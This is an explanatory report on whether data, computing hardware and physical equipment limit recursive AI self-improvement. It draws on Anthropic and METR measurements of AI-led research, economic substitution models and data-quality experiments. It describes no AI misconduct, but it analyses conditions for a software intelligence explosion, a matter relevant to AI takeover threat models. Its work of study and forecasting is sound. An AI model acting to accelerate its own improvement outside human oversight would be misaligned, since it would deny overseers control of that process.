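# Data collection and physical infrastructure as limits on recursive AI improvement

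## What is recursive improvement, and where do data and equipment enter it?

In recursive improvement, AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more with building the next ones. The idea was a thought experiment for decades, but by late 2026 the leading AI companies were using their own models for much of the programming and testing needed to develop new ones.

The speed of recursive improvement depends on data and physical equipment as well as software. Models learn from data, and some data exist only after someone records a task, runs an experiment or operates a machine in a real setting. Chips, laboratories and factories take time to build. Any of these inputs could become a bottleneck, meaning an input so scarce that adding more of the others barely raises output.

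### One turn of the loop

An AI model learns when a training program repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers until the model does well on a vast set of examples and practice tasks. *When AI builds itself*, from Claude's developer Anthropic, divides the work of building a leading model into engineering (writing the code, setting up the computers, overseeing the training) and research (choosing experiments and interpreting the results), and AI now helps with both.

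AI's help with AI development is easiest to measure in code. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

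Anthropic tests each new model on experimental work by giving it a program that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speedup on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup.

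Models also make training data for their successors. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes how a model can write many mathematics problems and keep only those whose answers pass a check. Training data that AI models or simulators produce, rather than recordings of people or the world, is called synthetic data. Companies also build reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks that a model practises by trial and error and that are scored automatically.

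The company then uses the code, findings and data to train the next model. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimated that this step takes about three months for a state-of-the-art system and identified it as the main delay in the loop. Smaller adjustments after the main training run take much less time. The new model is better at coding, running trials and making data, so the next turn of the loop starts with a more capable model. Part of the gain is algorithmic progress, the fall over time in the computation needed to reach a given level of capability. The loop still needs computing hardware, both to train the model that the company releases (training compute) and to run the research trials along the way (experimental compute).

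In April 2026, Anthropic published a small example of Claude doing nearly all the research itself. The question, from AI safety, was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Researchers were scored on how much they closed the gap between how well the weak supervisor does alone and how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. Two humans closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. A team of Claude agents, programs that act on their own over many steps, closed 97% in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

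### From Good's machine to three separate claims

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good reasoned that such a machine could design better machines, and that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement" in essays of 2001 and 2008, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). Economists took up the question in 2017 with a model of how automation, including the automation of research, might make growth accelerate. In practice, people at AI companies were pasting snippets from chatbots into their programs from about 2023, and by 2026 agents were running code and handing hours of work to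 other agents.

People often conflate three claims under these names. The most modest is that AI can automate AI research. Cunningham and colleagues count this as achieved when AI can, on its own, make technical improvements that at least match those of human researchers at equal cost. A company could reach that point and still employ researchers, because of regulation or because organisations change slowly.

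Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI systems are enough to keep progress speeding up while inputs from outside the loop, such as human labour and training compute, stay constant. Automating research does not guarantee this. Suppose AI takes over all of a company's research and progress triples in speed. If each further advance is then so much harder to find that the better AI cannot make up the difference, progress slows again, even though no human researchers are left to delay it. Cunningham and colleagues derive a formal condition for acceleration, and their rough calibration from September 2026 suggests that the loop did not yet meet it but was getting stronger.

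The same economists define an intelligence explosion in a strict mathematical sense, as capabilities going to infinity in a finite time. Most writers mean only that progress becomes very fast. In this looser sense, a software intelligence explosion is accelerating AI progress driven by AI improving AI software, with the stock of computing hardware held fixed. Forethought distinguishes it from feedback loops that involve improving hardware, which are slower because better chip designs take many months to pass through existing factories and into a new stock of chips, and new factories take years to build.

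Good went from automation to explosion in a single sentence. Diminishing returns could break that step, and so could a bottleneck.

### How much of AI research AI does in late 2026

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by time horizon, which is how long skilled people need for tasks that a model completes in half its attempts. When Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in March of that year, the best models had a time horizon of around 50 minutes, and the figure had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. By mid-2026 Anthropic put the doubling time at roughly four months and reported that METR had measured Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, close to the limit of what the existing tasks could measure. METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026),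 on November 20. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

A time horizon describes performance on self-contained, well-specified tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* advises readers to think of what a new hire or freelancer could finish in that time, not someone who already knows the project. Models do worse on work that calls for judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful, as Newsroom America also reports. The research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own daily work, and none met its standard for employees, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

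Company data also show a wide gap. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared task lengths that OpenAI and Google measured internally with estimates derived from METR's chart and general benchmark scores. At a success rate of 80%, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Time horizons are therefore useful for following the trend on clean tasks, but they are a poor guide to how much of a researcher's week a model can take over.

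The most direct evidence for this is Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026). Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), explains the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, messages and documents of July 2026 and grouped them into 542 categories at various levels of detail. Claude then investigated how each kind of task is done, and a separate Claude model rated AI's part in it on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. AI "leads" a task, one level below full autonomy, when it does most of the work from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. More than 90% of the work was rated as collaboration or higher, and none as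 fully autonomous.

Claude was grading Claude, so the level could be wrong, but a steady bias would not explain the steep rise since February. Anthropic also reports that large gaps remain when Claude has to choose goals, in both engineering and research.

Another approach is to ask whether the models themselves are improving faster. A METR team spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying this, reviewing internal data and interviewing roughly 15 employees. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and it drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included.

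METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That finding bears directly on data and equipment, but outsiders can hardly check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the redactions included the analysis of various bottlenecks. A doubled pace could also be a one-off jump. It shows that AI is speeding up AI research, but not that the speed-up can cause further speed-ups.

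### What the loop may need from outside the computer

AI research is unusually convenient to automate because AI companies can study their own workflows, generate much of the data themselves and test most results on a computer. But much of what researchers know is never recorded. Although code is abundant, there is little data on how a good researcher decides which experiment is worth running. To collect that data, companies may have to record researchers' screens as they work.

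It may also mean buying expert time, which is scarce in some fields. Peter McIntyre, who runs Trajectory Labs, which builds reinforcement learning environments, told Transformer that there are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire". Red teamers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and McIntyre's company needs them to design tasks that train models to withstand such attacks. AI companies' spending on outside data has risen to billions of dollars a year, still far below the tens of billions they spend on computing.

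Much skilled work happens away from a screen, so recording it requires sensors. A head-mounted camera produces egocentric video, which is filmed from the worker's viewpoint. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the policy institute GovAI, imagines every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wearing a camera and narrating their work. He suspects AI developers would need months of such recordings just to begin.

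Other knowledge has yet to be discovered. Research on chips, unlike research on software, requires experiments in the physical world, as does research in medicine and most of the sciences. Some experiments take as long as the process they measure, so an AI might have to wait 60 years to learn which medicines slow ageing. To expand chip production without human labour, robots would have to mine and transport the raw materials, and build and run the factories.

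Customers are also a source of data. They use products in situations that the makers never thought to simulate, and businesses hold records of their own work that no AI company can download. But many businesses buy AI services only if the seller promises never to train on their data.

The amount of outside data and equipment the loop requires depends on sample efficiency, or how little data a learner needs to acquire a skill. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice, while Waymo's self-driving cars needed many orders of magnitude more. If AI research itself produced a learner closer to the teenager, the loop would still need the same kinds of data and equipment, but less of each.

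### Sorting the shortages

In *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Tom Davidson of Forethought classifies data shortages in two ways. One, which he credits to Herbie Bradley, is by what is missing. A developer may lack quantity (more data of a kind it already has), quality (data showing the same skills performed better) or coverage (data on skills not yet represented). Gaps in quality and coverage can be hard to tell apart. For example, a developer may have thousands of finished financial spreadsheets but no record of anyone building one step by step. Davidson counts this as a gap in coverage because the data don't show the skill of building them.

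The other classification sorts shortages by when they occur. In the first phase, the automation of AI research, progress continues much as it has until AI matches people at that research. Davidson considers this point reached when a company would make about as much research progress with only its AIs as with only its human researchers. A software intelligence explosion may follow inside a data centre, with AI's research skills growing fast and its other skills perhaps much more slowly. AI then learns thousands of particular jobs across the economy during broad deployment.

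| Phase | Quantity | Quality | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automating AI research | More web text of the kind that models already train on | Experts' step-by-step solutions to hard mathematics problems | Recordings of researchers choosing which experiment to run |
| Software intelligence explosion | Fresh data for each new experiment (Davidson expects no shortage, since experiments can reuse the same data) | Practice tasks that teach AI to write better software than any in existence | Varied explanations and uses of a technique that AI has only just invented |
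| Broad deployment | More hours of video from a job that cameras have already sampled | Recordings of the best practitioners in place of average ones | Data on how to operate the machines in a factory |

Davidson leaves the bottom row undivided and discusses it mainly as a problem of coverage, so that row's first two entries just apply the definitions. The overall conclusion, that data shortages would slow a software intelligence explosion but not stop it from accelerating, rests on separate arguments about the middle and bottom rows.

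The table covers only data, but equipment matters too. Some data cannot be collected without it. Recording how a factory's machines behave, for example, requires the factory and sensors. Equipment can also run short when data does not, as when a research team has plenty of ideas and data but too few chips to test the ideas.

Such shortages may affect the loop itself differently from what it can do in the world, because the loop needs only the skills that AI research uses. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish these narrow capabilities from the broad ones that most valuable work requires, and allow that the narrow ones could advance rapidly on their own. A company with no data on factory work could see its research accelerate and still have nothing to offer a factory. A shortage of chips for experiments would hold back the next model while the current one kept spreading through the economy.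 But sales of AI products help pay for more chips and data collection, so slow adoption in the wider economy could eventually leave the loop short of money.

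## How can one scarce input hold back a self-improving system?

The simplest way for an input to hold back research is to take up time that faster thinking cannot shorten. Suppose a team spends 80 days of a 100-day research cycle thinking and programming, and the other 20 waiting for something physical, such as cells growing in a dish. If AI makes the thinking and programming 100 times faster, the 80 days shrink to 0.8 and the cycle takes 20.8 days, which is 4.8 times as fast as before. Even if that work were instant, the 20 days of waiting would remain, limiting the team to five times its original pace. Halving the wait as well as speeding up the work 100 times would shorten the cycle to 10.8 days, making it more than nine times as fast as the original.

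This calculation assumes that every cycle involves the same wait. But a team with abundant AI labour might think harder about each experiment and so need fewer. How much AI can achieve with a fixed stock of data or equipment depends on how far extra thinking can substitute for more of either.

### How easily can thinking replace data or equipment?

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, a number for how easily one input can replace another. They often put it into a constant-elasticity production function, which assumes that the number stays the same however lopsided the mix of inputs becomes. With two inputs of equal weight, the function is:

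Output = (½ × D^r + ½ × L^r)^(1/r), where r = (s − 1) / s

Here D is data or equipment, L is AI labour and s is the elasticity of substitution. When s = 1 the formula is undefined, and output is instead the square root of D × L. Suppose both inputs start at 1, so output is also 1, and AI labour then increases while D stays fixed.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 100 times the AI labour | Output with a million times the AI labour | Ceiling |
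|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5.3 | 14 | 16 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | none |
| 2 | 30 | about 250,000 | none |

The ceiling exists because r is negative when the elasticity is below one. AI labour raised to a negative power shrinks towards zero as AI labour grows, which leaves only the term containing D and its weight. More AI labour then adds almost nothing, while doubling D doubles the ceiling. When the elasticity is above one, r is positive and the AI labour term grows without limit, so AI labour can keep raising output even if D stays fixed. The waiting-time calculation uses the same function with an elasticity of 0.5 and weights of one-fifth and four-fifths.

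When the elasticity is just below one, a small change in it greatly changes the ceiling. An elasticity of 0.8 gives a ceiling of 16, but 0.9 gives 512. Economists usually can't measure the elasticity precisely enough to tell whether a shortage would stop a software intelligence explosion early or only after enormous progress.

### Weak links in growth

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) applies this function to whole economies. It treats production as a large set of tasks with an elasticity of substitution below one, and calls this a "weak link" function because the tasks with the least output limit the total. When machines make some tasks cheap, spending shifts towards the tasks that remain expensive. This is Baumol's cost disease, which William Baumol described in the 1960s. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of a desktop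 computer, which has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s but does not make its user 100 million times more productive.

Aghion and his co-authors then used the same function for research. If AI takes over some research tasks and then stops advancing, the remaining human tasks eventually limit how fast research can go. Research gets a one-off boost, and under their usual assumptions long-run growth returns to its old rate. If AI instead keeps taking over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks, a fixed number of researchers can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, and growth stays higher. Full automation can make growth explode, but only if new ideas do not become harder to find too quickly.

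They also considered an AI whose productivity at cognitive tasks goes to infinity. If physical tasks are essential, the direct effect on output may be modest. To raise output further, the AI would have to improve the physical tasks too, and some of those have natural limits. Computing speeds rose by a factor of about 100 billion between the Second World War and 2016, but power plants made modest gains because thermodynamics limits how much of a fuel's heat an engine can turn into work.

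In these models the scarce input is usually human labour, but the argument also applies to data and equipment. If AI research needs recordings of surgeons at work and nobody makes them, the lack of recordings holds back the research.

### When output feeds back into the next turn

The worked example increases AI labour once, from outside. In recursive improvement, each turn's output supplies the next turn's AI labour, so the loop depends on how much each turn returns. Cunningham and colleagues express this through a different kind of elasticity: the percentage by which a result rises when one of its inputs rises by 1%. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration, with human labour and computing hardware fixed, is a sum:

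direct effect of algorithms on new discoveries + (effect of algorithms on capabilities × effect of capabilities on new discoveries) > 1

The direct effect reflects whether past discoveries make the next ones easier or harder to find. In most industries it is well below one. The product in brackets represents the AI loop.

A small data shortage can be enough to turn a rising percentage rate of improvement into a falling one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% better algorithms directly raise the rate of discovery by 0.4%. They also raise capabilities by 1%, and each 1% of capability adds 0.7% to discovery. The total is 1.1%, which is more than the initial 1%, so progress accelerates. Now suppose that data run short, and 1% better algorithms raise capabilities by only 0.8%. The total falls to 0.96%, so models keep improving, but at a declining percentage rate.

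Cunningham and colleagues count data among the inputs to capabilities, and experimental compute among the inputs to new algorithms. A data shortage therefore weakens the step from better algorithms to better models, while a shortage of experimental compute weakens the step from better models to better algorithms. Either shortage can stop the acceleration because the strength of the loop is the product of the strengths of the two steps.

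In the production function, each additional 1% of AI labour adds less to output as AI labour grows. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.8, the gain is 0.5% at the start but only 0.24% once AI labour has grown 100-fold. With an elasticity of 0.5, it falls to 0.01% after the same growth. A self-improvement loop could therefore accelerate for a while and then stall. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt and expect it because AI is likely to be much better at improving some parts of model training than others. Some parts also have little room for improvement. For example, a program that already runs at half the maximum possible efficiency can only double its speed.

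The condition covers only the narrow capabilities that AI research uses. Cunningham and colleagues extend it to the broad capabilities that most valuable work needs by adding a term for how the benefit of better algorithms changes as algorithms improve. Suppose the total for the research loop is 1.1, but each 1% gain in algorithms shrinks that benefit by 0.2%, perhaps because nobody has collected data on the practical skills involved. The total for broad capabilities is then 0.9, so progress in useful work slows down even as research ability accelerates.

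Cunningham and colleagues note that the split between narrow and practical skills might not last, because a system pursuing narrow benchmarks might discover algorithms that learn from far less data, which would spread the gains to practical skills. They also expect narrow progress to extend beyond AI research, because much of mathematics and programming is just as easy to check automatically. An economy could therefore gain from progress in these fields while work with slower or vaguer feedback changed little.

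Revenue can ease some shortages, since sales of better models help pay for more data and computing. This loop can run even if algorithms do not improve. Cunningham and colleagues assume that new data arrive in proportion to output, so twice the revenue buys twice as much new data each year. That is reasonable for recordings a company can commission, but too optimistic for data from a ten-year experiment or a factory that does not exist yet. For now, investors fund most of AI companies' spending, so data budgets can grow faster than revenue as long as investors expect a return.

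### Has the loop reached the threshold?

To test their condition against data, Cunningham and colleagues left out the revenue loop, which they expect to be slower. They measured capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Past trends suggest that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both tripled each year, so tripling effort yielded about a tripling in efficiency. That gain in efficiency is worth about seven points on the index. For the loop to sustain itself, those seven points must in turn triple research effort, so each point must raise it by roughly 15%.

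Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clearly established benefit for engineers' productivity. Anthropic staff later reported that AI made them about four times as productive, which works out to about 9% for each of the 16 points. The researchers consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. But 9% is an average over a period in which the benefit was probably growing, so the latest point may have added more than the first.

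The threshold is only as reliable as the estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. One of the listed studies puts the rate at tenfold when it includes every stage of training. With tenfold progress and everything else unchanged, the threshold drops to about 7%, and the loop would already be above it. Faster growth in research effort raises the threshold, and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The calculation also assumes that better algorithms and more training compute raise capabilities in the same way, though some algorithms help only in very large models.

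This calculation does not treat data as a separate input. The trends already include the effect of past growth in data, so the 15% threshold depends on data continuing to contribute as they have. If new data became harder to get, each tripling of research effort would produce less progress and the threshold would rise.

Better figures would have to come from the AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how much they spend on staff, data, experiments and running AI systems that do research, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Spending is informative because a company that divides its budget efficiently spends more on inputs where an extra 1% helps more. They also suggest that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would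 make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, used a weak-link model to examine whether recent trends could support long-run acceleration. The model tracks the share of research tasks AI can do and the amount of work it gets out of each unit of computing. Both have to improve fast enough to sustain acceleration. If AI became more efficient but could not take on new tasks, the tasks that still needed people would limit progress. If it took on new tasks without becoming more efficient, the same amount of computing would have to cover more and more work.

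Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published evidence, and progress accelerated in 49% of them. Tadepalli warns against treating that share as a probability. The elasticity of substitution between tasks had surprisingly little influence, even though it ranged from 0 to 0.83. Knowing it exactly would remove only 2% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing how fast AI becomes cheaper to run would remove 45%.

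One reason is that the ceiling in this model can rise. At Tadepalli's central elasticity of 0.61, each halving of the share of tasks that only people can do raises the ceiling almost sixfold. The weights in the worked example were fixed at one-half, but a real research programme can reorganise so that fewer tasks depend on the scarce input. However, the model covers only the replacement of human labour by AI labour. It leaves out experimental compute and data, so it cannot show whether AI research could reorganise around a shortage of either.

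### What AI companies' spending shows about computing

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between research computing and researchers, which is how strongly companies shift from one to the other when their relative prices change. They assembled 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries over that period, so if it can easily replace researchers, companies should have bought a lot more of it per employee.

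Measured this way, the elasticity is 2.58, which means that computing and labour replace each other easily. But as models grow, testing an idea at a realistic scale takes more computing, so Whitfill and Wu ran a second analysis that counts how many experiments a company can afford to run at close to the size of the largest models. These experiments became more expensive relative to salaries, even though each calculation became cheaper. The estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that adding researchers achieves nothing without more large experiments.

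These results have opposite implications in Whitfill and Wu's model. If the elasticity is above one, a software intelligence explosion is possible, as long as new ideas do not become harder to find too quickly. If it is below one, an explosion requires each improvement to make further ones so much easier that human researchers could have set it off by themselves, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

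If the elasticity of substitution between computing and research labor is exactly one, a fixed stock of computing does not cap progress, but it still weakens the self-improvement loop. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, gave computing a weight of two-thirds in this case. That cut the estimated return to research to about a third, below the level needed for acceleration.

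The choice between 2.58 and −0.10 depends on whether small experiments can reveal what will work in large models. Whitfill and Wu argue that if raw computing were the right measure, adding model size to the analysis should not have changed the answer, but the answer changed completely. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that near-frontier experiments are not the bottleneck. Over the previous decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI computing, so the world could run fewer of these experiments. If they were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it did not.

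The data are too weak to settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they used a press report about OpenAI in 2024 to assume that it was always one-third of training compute. If the true ratio changed over time, both estimates could be wrong, and the one based on large experiments could be badly wrong. They also used job advertisements and similar sources to fill gaps in the salary figures. When they calculated computing prices differently, the higher estimate fell from 2.58 to below one, at 0.89.

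### Why nobody has a similar number for data

No comparable estimate appears to exist for data in AI research. Whitfill and Wu's method needs quantities and prices for each input, across several companies and years, and data lack the natural unit and rental price that computing has. An hour of egocentric video, an expert's solution to a mathematics problem and a reinforcement learning environment have no unit in common, and the same recording can be valuable to one company and useless to another that already has plenty like it.

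Companies also keep their data budgets private. Cunningham and colleagues found hardly any estimates of this spending, and suggest piecing together partial figures from suppliers such as Surge AI and Scale AI. Ho and Whitfill propose experiments to measure how much of the progress in AI software comes from data.

*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) studies the question on a smaller scale, deriving elasticities of substitution between data, computing and model size for training computer-vision models. These elasticities show how different mixes of inputs can reach the same accuracy on a fixed task, but not whether a million AI researchers could find a way to manage without new data.

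The closest evidence for laboratories comes from studies of research across the whole US economy. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023), in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, compared the stock of research capital with the number of researchers from 1968 to 2019, measuring output by patent applications. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 to 0.8. If the two inputs had equal weights, adding researchers alone could raise research output to no more than 5 to 16 times its starting level. *The Role of R&D Factors in Economic Growth*, a US Census Bureau working paper, attributes at least 77% of the growth in ideas since the early 1960s to inputs other than labour.

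Both papers support the view that research needs more than thinkers. But they count everything from office computers to particle accelerators as research capital, and patents are a rough measure of discovery. A single figure for the whole economy also cannot show whether chemistry research depends more on equipment than software research does.

### Far from today's mix of inputs

All these estimates come from periods when labour and equipment changed gradually. In Growiec and colleagues' data, research capital per researcher roughly doubled over half a century. A software intelligence explosion would instead greatly reduce equipment per researcher, because AI labour would multiply by 100 or far more within a few years while equipment barely changed. The constant-elasticity function gives an answer for that case only because it assumes that the elasticity never changes.

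Forethought gives several reasons to be wary of applying figures from other industries to AI research. A widely used estimate of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in American manufacturing is 0.7. Applied to AI research with equal weights, it would cap software progress at about six times its present speed. Estimates from across the economy give caps between 2 and 100 times. Forethought considers a cap below ten implausible for AI, because abundant AI researchers could redesign experiments, stop unpromising ones early and optimise every part of the software. AI researchers can also test ideas on much smaller models, an option with no equivalent in a washing-machine factory.

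It also argues that substitution becomes easier over time. In the short run, extra workers have to share the existing machines. In the long run, firms invent methods that suit the new mix of workers and machines, and long-run estimates of substitutability do tend to be higher. AI researchers who think quickly might shorten that adjustment from years to weeks. If AI has several independent routes to better software, it needs only one that avoids the scarce input. Forethought therefore expects computing to be a weak constraint early in a software intelligence explosion and possibly a strong one later.

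But the elasticity could just as well decline as the mix of inputs moves far from today's. A laboratory with abundant AI labour would first replace the experiments that careful reasoning can replace. Only experiments with no substitute would remain, and each further increase in AI labour would then achieve less than the earlier record suggested.

Forethought's case is also stronger for computing than for the other scarce inputs. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments of the same kind on the same chips. Better sample efficiency similarly lets a company learn more from data it already holds, but it cannot supply a recording of a skill that nobody has recorded. With laboratory equipment, AI can choose more informative experiments and waste fewer, but it cannot make cells divide faster, so a biologist who needs the result of a 20-day experiment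 still has to wait the full 20 days.

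## How much of past progress in AI came from better data?

Forecasters of a software intelligence explosion start from the pace of algorithmic progress so far and estimate how it would change if AI did the research. But part of that progress came from better training data, much of it drawn from text already on the web. If better data accounts for most of the progress, the forecasts extrapolate a trend that relied on a limited stock of data. Tom Davidson of Forethought accepts that existing forecasts, including Davidson's own, have been too aggressive if data quality becomes much harder to improve once an explosion begins.

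### What is left after computing

Researchers estimate algorithmic progress indirectly. They measure how much capabilities grew, subtract the part explained by extra training compute, and attribute the remainder to algorithms. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 operations (single calculations) and its best of 2026 with 3 × 10^25. Matching the 2026 model using 2025 methods would have taken 10^26 operations, so the new methods are about 3.3 times as efficient. The remainder includes everything except compute, so a better filter for web pages counts as algorithmic progress, as does a better model design.

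Estimates of the remainder vary widely. In 2024 Anson Ho of Epoch AI and colleagues estimated that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 64. A later paper by Ho's group, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), gives a main estimate of sixfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gets 16 to 60 times by following only the models that reached each level of capability with the least computation up to that point. Ho's best guess, for all stages of training, is tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

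One reason for the spread is that companies rarely publish their training compute, so each estimate depends on a few models. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to a 244-million-fold gain over a year. The 2024 estimate also assumed that all companies had equally good software at any given date. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that correcting this could reduce the estimated growth rate by up to a factor of nine. Ho calls this objection potentially devastating.

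Some of the measured gain may also come from uncounted computation. A small model can learn from a larger model's output with little compute, and estimates usually include only the small model's training. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of the model it learned from, with 3% of the training compute.

Ho doubts that new algorithms alone could account for such fast progress. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so tenfold progress a year would make its methods about a million times as efficient. Yet the two models have much the same basic design. Ho suggests that better data could help explain the progress, as could methods whose benefits grow with the size of the training run.

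### The argument for data

Ho thinks the best argument for the importance of data comes from Beren Millidge, who made it in August 2025 from experience in the field, without much systematic evidence. Millidge compared Meta's Llama 2 with Alibaba's later Qwen3. According to Millidge, the two models have practically identical designs and training set-ups, but Qwen3 performs far better. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on lightly filtered web pages, whereas Alibaba trained Qwen3 on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions that target the skills benchmarks measure.

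The comparison does not isolate data quality, because Qwen3's dataset is also larger, and training on more text takes more computation. "Better" also depends on the test. Millidge expects Llama 2 to be more accurate than Qwen3 about obscure forum posts from 2008, but no benchmark measures this.

To settle the question, Millidge suggested training old and new model designs on both old and new data, with training compute held fixed, to see where the gains come from.

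### Swapping recipes and text collections

In September 2026, Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han published an experiment of this kind on Patel's podcast site. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public model recipe (a design and its training method) and one public text collection. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The oldest collection, OpenWebText, contains web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, contains text from scrapes of the whole web that a trained classifier selected as likely to improve a model.

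Patel and Han trained all 49 combinations with about 3 × 10^18 operations each, ran further trials at budgets from 10^17 to 10^19, and searched for the best balance between model size and amount of text at each budget. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, because loss, a common measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, is an unfair comparison when models learned from different kinds of text. They then calculated how much less computation each recipe or collection needed to reach the same score.

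At 10^19 operations, the 2025 data were 12.0 times as efficient as the 2019 data, and the 2025 recipe was 3.7 times as efficient as the 2019 recipe. On a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply, data contributed about two-thirds of the improvement.

The recipe and the text affected benchmark scores nearly independently. A formula that added one number for each explained 88% of the variation in scores, so better data helped whichever recipe a model used. Changing both together raised computational efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, which is less than the 44-fold gain from multiplying the separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7. Both figures are far below the 729-fold gain implied by the usual estimate of threefold progress a year, so the experiment leaves much of that estimate unexplained.

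*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a similar split for a different case. For $73, a program called nanochat can train a model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. By the essay's rough guess, cheaper hardware cut the cost by a factor of 6, better learning algorithms by 5, engineering by 2.5 and better data by 8. But the nanochat model is tiny too, so the comparison adds little evidence about large models.

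Training a leading model takes roughly a million times as much computation as the largest runs in Patel and Han's experiment. Patel and Han warn that data quality may matter less at that scale, because a large model can learn from good text even when it is mixed with plenty of poor text. Strict filtering also leaves so little text that a large model has to train on it dozens of times, which works less well than using a larger collection of more mixed quality. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites a paper whose results suggest that, with enough computation, it is best not to filter at all.

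The choice of tests also affected the results. Models trained on the Pile, a collection that includes medical papers, computer code and patents, did worse than those trained on OpenWebText. Patel and Han suspect that the Pile's specialist text was little help with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. The tests could therefore miss gains from covering a wider range of text.

The experiment covered only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Many recent gains came from the reinforcement learning that follows. The experiment also measured only how much computation the recipes saved, although much research on model design has made larger training runs possible, for example by keeping them stable across thousands of chips.

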